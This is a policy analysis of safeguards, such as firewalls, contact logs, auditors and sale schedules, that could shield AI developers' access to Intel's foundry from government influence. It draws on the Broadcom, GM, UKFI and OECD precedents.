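In 2017 the FTC allowed the chip company Broadcom to buy Brocade for $5.9 billion on the condition that it set up an information barrier. Brocade and Cisco were the only two makers of fibre channel switches, which connect servers to storage in data centres. Broadcom helped Cisco develop the custom chip inside its switches, so it knew a lot about Cisco's plans. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, Broadcom could have used this knowledge to weaken Cisco, or the knowledge could have made it easier for the two switch makers to coordinate and raise prices.

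The FTC's *Decision and Order* required Broadcom to put the team that worked on Cisco's chips in a separate building or, if none was available, in a secure part of a shared one. The team needed its own computer system that only authorised staff could use. They had to sign confidentiality agreements, and could use Cisco's information only to design, make and sell chips for Cisco. Anyone who had seen that information and then left the team had to wait 12 months before working on Brocade's competing products. Broadcom's most senior managers were exempt from the waiting period because they supervised both businesses.

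The order provided for a monitor chosen by the FTC and paid by Broadcom, with full access to Broadcom's staff, records and buildings. Broadcom could object to the choice only on reasonable grounds. The monitor had to report to the FTC within 30 days of starting, then every six months for two years, then annually. The monitor's term was five years, but the order lasts until August 2027. Unless the FTC extended the term, Broadcom has had no monitor for the last few years.

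The barrier protected only Cisco's information, so Broadcom could have raised Cisco's prices or delayed its chip deliveries without breaking the order, though Cisco's own contracts may have prevented this. Intel could use a similar barrier to separate its foundry from the divisions that sell Intel's own processors. It would also need rules on price, place in the queue, and what Intel may tell the government.

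### General Motors and the limits of a hands-off policy

The US Treasury received 60.8% of General Motors (GM) when it financed the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009. *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2009) set out four principles. The Treasury would sell its shares as soon as practicable, set any conditions at the start, stay out of daily operations after that, and vote only on directors and major corporate decisions. No government employee could join the board, although the government designated ten of the 13 directors.

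The upfront conditions still gave officials considerable influence. GM's plan included building a small car in an idle American factory, and as a lender the government required a certain portion of production to stay in the United States. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010), a report by Congress's auditor, noted that such requirements could reduce the value of the government's shares.

Congress was less restrained than the Treasury. Between May and December 2009, its members sent 277 letters to GM and Chrysler, another carmaker the government had rescued. About 155 of them asked the companies to change their operations or made clear that the writer wanted a change. Most of these requests concerned plans to close particular dealerships. Congress also passed a law that let dealers take the closures to binding arbitration. The Treasury's principles did not prevent this, because they applied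 only to how the government managed its shares.

White House and Treasury officials appear to have followed the principles more closely. GAO examined 109 of their emails to senior executives and found only two in which officials asked for a change or said they wanted one. But about a third of the emails were to arrange a call or meeting, and they do not show what officials said there. GM's system also deleted incoming messages after 60 days unless someone saved them. The companies told GAO that political pressure had not made them act against their own interests, though they had little reason to admit it if it had.

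The government cut its stake in GM by nearly half in the company's November 2010 share offering, according to *Statement on General Motors Company* (Obama, 2010). It sold the rest by the end of 2013.

### Britain's arm's-length shareholder

After the 2008 crisis, the British government spent almost £45.4 billion on shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland. It created a company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to hold those shares and the ones it owned in another bank, Lloyds. UKFI's stated aim was to manage the shares commercially, according to UK Parliament's *Royal Bank of Scotland branch closures*.

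*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, said that the government had interfered in both banks anyway, particularly RBS. Sometimes it did so directly, and sometimes it appeared to have used UKFI "as its proxy", according to The Independent. The commission feared that people would increasingly see UKFI as a "fig leaf" for government control. It recommended closing UKFI and making the Treasury openly responsible, because it thought more distance was very unlikely to stop the interference, Mortgage Solutions (2013) reported.

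UKFI's head, James Leigh-Pemberton, rejected this description. He told MPs that UKFI controlled its own day-to-day operations (Treasury Committee, *UK Financial Investments Ltd*, 2014). Both accounts could be accurate, since ministers could settle the most important questions while UKFI ran its daily work. UKFI continued until March 2018, when UKGI took over its staff and duties.

The commission's criticism points to a risk in moving a government's chip shares into a separate body. A minister's request may look more innocent when it reaches the company as advice from a commercial shareholder.

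### The OECD's rules on competitive neutrality

The OECD's 2021 Recommendation on Competitive Neutrality asks governments to let all companies compete on equal terms, whoever owns them. Under it, governments should not, for example, offer selected companies cheap loans or tax breaks that distort competition. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises also ask governments to separate the management of their shares from market regulation. Neither document is legally binding.

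These rules were written mainly to protect a state-owned company's competitors, not its customers. They are more clearly relevant to Samsung, which competes with Intel's foundry, than to an AI developer that wants Intel's wafers. They would matter more to developers if the US government bought part of OpenAI and a state-linked supplier then gave OpenAI priority, because OpenAI's advantage would come from state ownership. The guidelines on state-owned enterprises are also aimed at government-controlled companies, so they may not apply to a small passive stake like the one in Intel.

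### Six terms a chip supplier could adopt

| Safeguard | A breach it would catch | A breach it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination promise | A higher price for a developer because it criticised the government | A smaller allocation that the supplier blames on a doubtful forecast |
| Wall around customer data | A manager telling an official when a developer's chip will launch | A delay to that chip, if nobody passes on any information |
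| Public log of officials' contacts | A call asking the supplier to refuse a developer | A supplier that guesses what officials want |
| Outside auditor of allocation | An unexplained cut to one customer's wafers | A developer that never applied because it expected a refusal |
| Separation of shareholder from regulator | An official who weighs the value of the shares when granting a licence | A president who gives both bodies the same instruction |
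| Schedule for sale | A government that keeps its shares to preserve its influence | Pressure through tariffs or export licences after the sale |

A non-discrimination promise should list the reasons a supplier may not use for treating customers differently. Intel could agree to ignore a customer's politics, public statements and disputes with the government, but keep its discounts for large orders and prepayment. It could also publish its rule for shortages, such as giving every customer the same percentage of its confirmed order. Intel's contract with the government contains no non-discrimination promise. If Intel put one in each foundry contract, customers could enforce it themselves. Private arbitration would let them enforce it without revealing their chip plans in open court.

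The firewall would have to keep customer data from government officials as well as from the supplier's own product divisions. Intel could agree that its briefings to the Commerce Department will not name customers or include any total that covers fewer than, say, five companies. A firewall exemption for senior managers like Broadcom's would be a serious weakness at Intel, because Intel's chief executive takes part in these briefings. Laws that require disclosure, such as the foundry rules, would still apply.

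GM's experience suggests that a log of contacts should include members of Congress and cover calls and meetings as well as letters. Each entry would give the date, the official's name and what the official asked for. The supplier could tell the affected customer immediately and publish the entry a few months later without the customer's name. Such a log would also have recorded officials' efforts to find customers for Intel. Officials might use intermediaries to avoid the log, but an executive who failed to record contact through an intermediary would be breaking a clear rule.

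The auditor would examine the order book, which outsiders cannot see. Suppose a foundry fills 75% of most customers' orders but only 50% of one developer's because, it says, it doubted the developer's forecast. The auditor could check how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts were, and whether the foundry made similar cuts for customers with similar records. This check would work less well for a new developer with no record.

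Intel could copy only part of Broadcom's arrangement, in which the company pays the monitor and the regulator chooses it. Intel's auditor would be looking for improper influence by the federal government, so a federal agency should not choose it. Intel's foundry customers could choose the auditor together. The appointment should last longer than the roughly five years it takes to move to a new foundry, so that customers do not lose the protection just as they become dependent on Intel.

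Separating the shareholder from the regulator would be a larger change in the United States, where the Commerce Department is both. GAO described how, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the government's stake in the insurer AIG into a trust run by independent trustees, which reduced the conflict between owning the company and regulating it. The Treasury believed that the rescue law prevented it from doing the same with its other shares, and managing them directly gave it more control. Trustees for the Intel shares would need protection from dismissal and a duty to publish any instructions they received, or they could end up in UKFI's position.

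A schedule for selling government shares would have to be firmer than the Treasury's promise at GM, which set no date. GAO pointed out that selling quickly could conflict with getting the best return for taxpayers, and its *TARP* (2011) still described the Treasury's goals as competing. Commerce has been free to sell its Intel shares since August 2026 but does not have to. A schedule could require it to sell a quarter of the original holding each year, whatever the price. Taxpayers would miss out on any later rise in the price of the shares sold, but officials would have less to gain each year from steering customers to Intel.

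Suppliers may not want to accept these safeguards. Nvidia offered its commitments because it needed regulators' approval to buy Arm, and a foundry with full order books has no similar incentive. Intel has more reason to accept them because it is still trying to win customers who may worry about its government shareholder. Congress could also make some of them a condition of future grants.

### An exception for security

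A government may object to equal treatment because it supports a chipmaker in order to put some customers first. It might need chips for a weapon, or want to keep accelerators away from a company that works with a hostile military. These aims are legitimate, and a supplier that promised to treat every customer equally could not serve them.

A supplier could publish an exception to its equal-treatment policy that applies only when it receives a written order specifying the legal power behind it, the quantity of chips and an end date. The supplier would spread the resulting delays evenly among its other customers. If the order was secret, an auditor with security clearance could check it, and the supplier could later publish the total number of wafers involved without saying what they were for. American priority-rated orders already meet some of these conditions.

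The exception would be much less useful if officials could describe any dispute as a security matter. Two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was retaliation. The supplier's policy could therefore exclude from the exception any request based on a developer's public statements or on the limits the developer sets for its own products. The policy could also let the developer respond before the supplier changes the developer's allocation.

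Officials would probably resist the exclusion for product limits, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could be a genuine security concern. A supplier also cannot use its own policy to disobey a lawful order, so the policy would mainly help it refuse requests that have no legal force.
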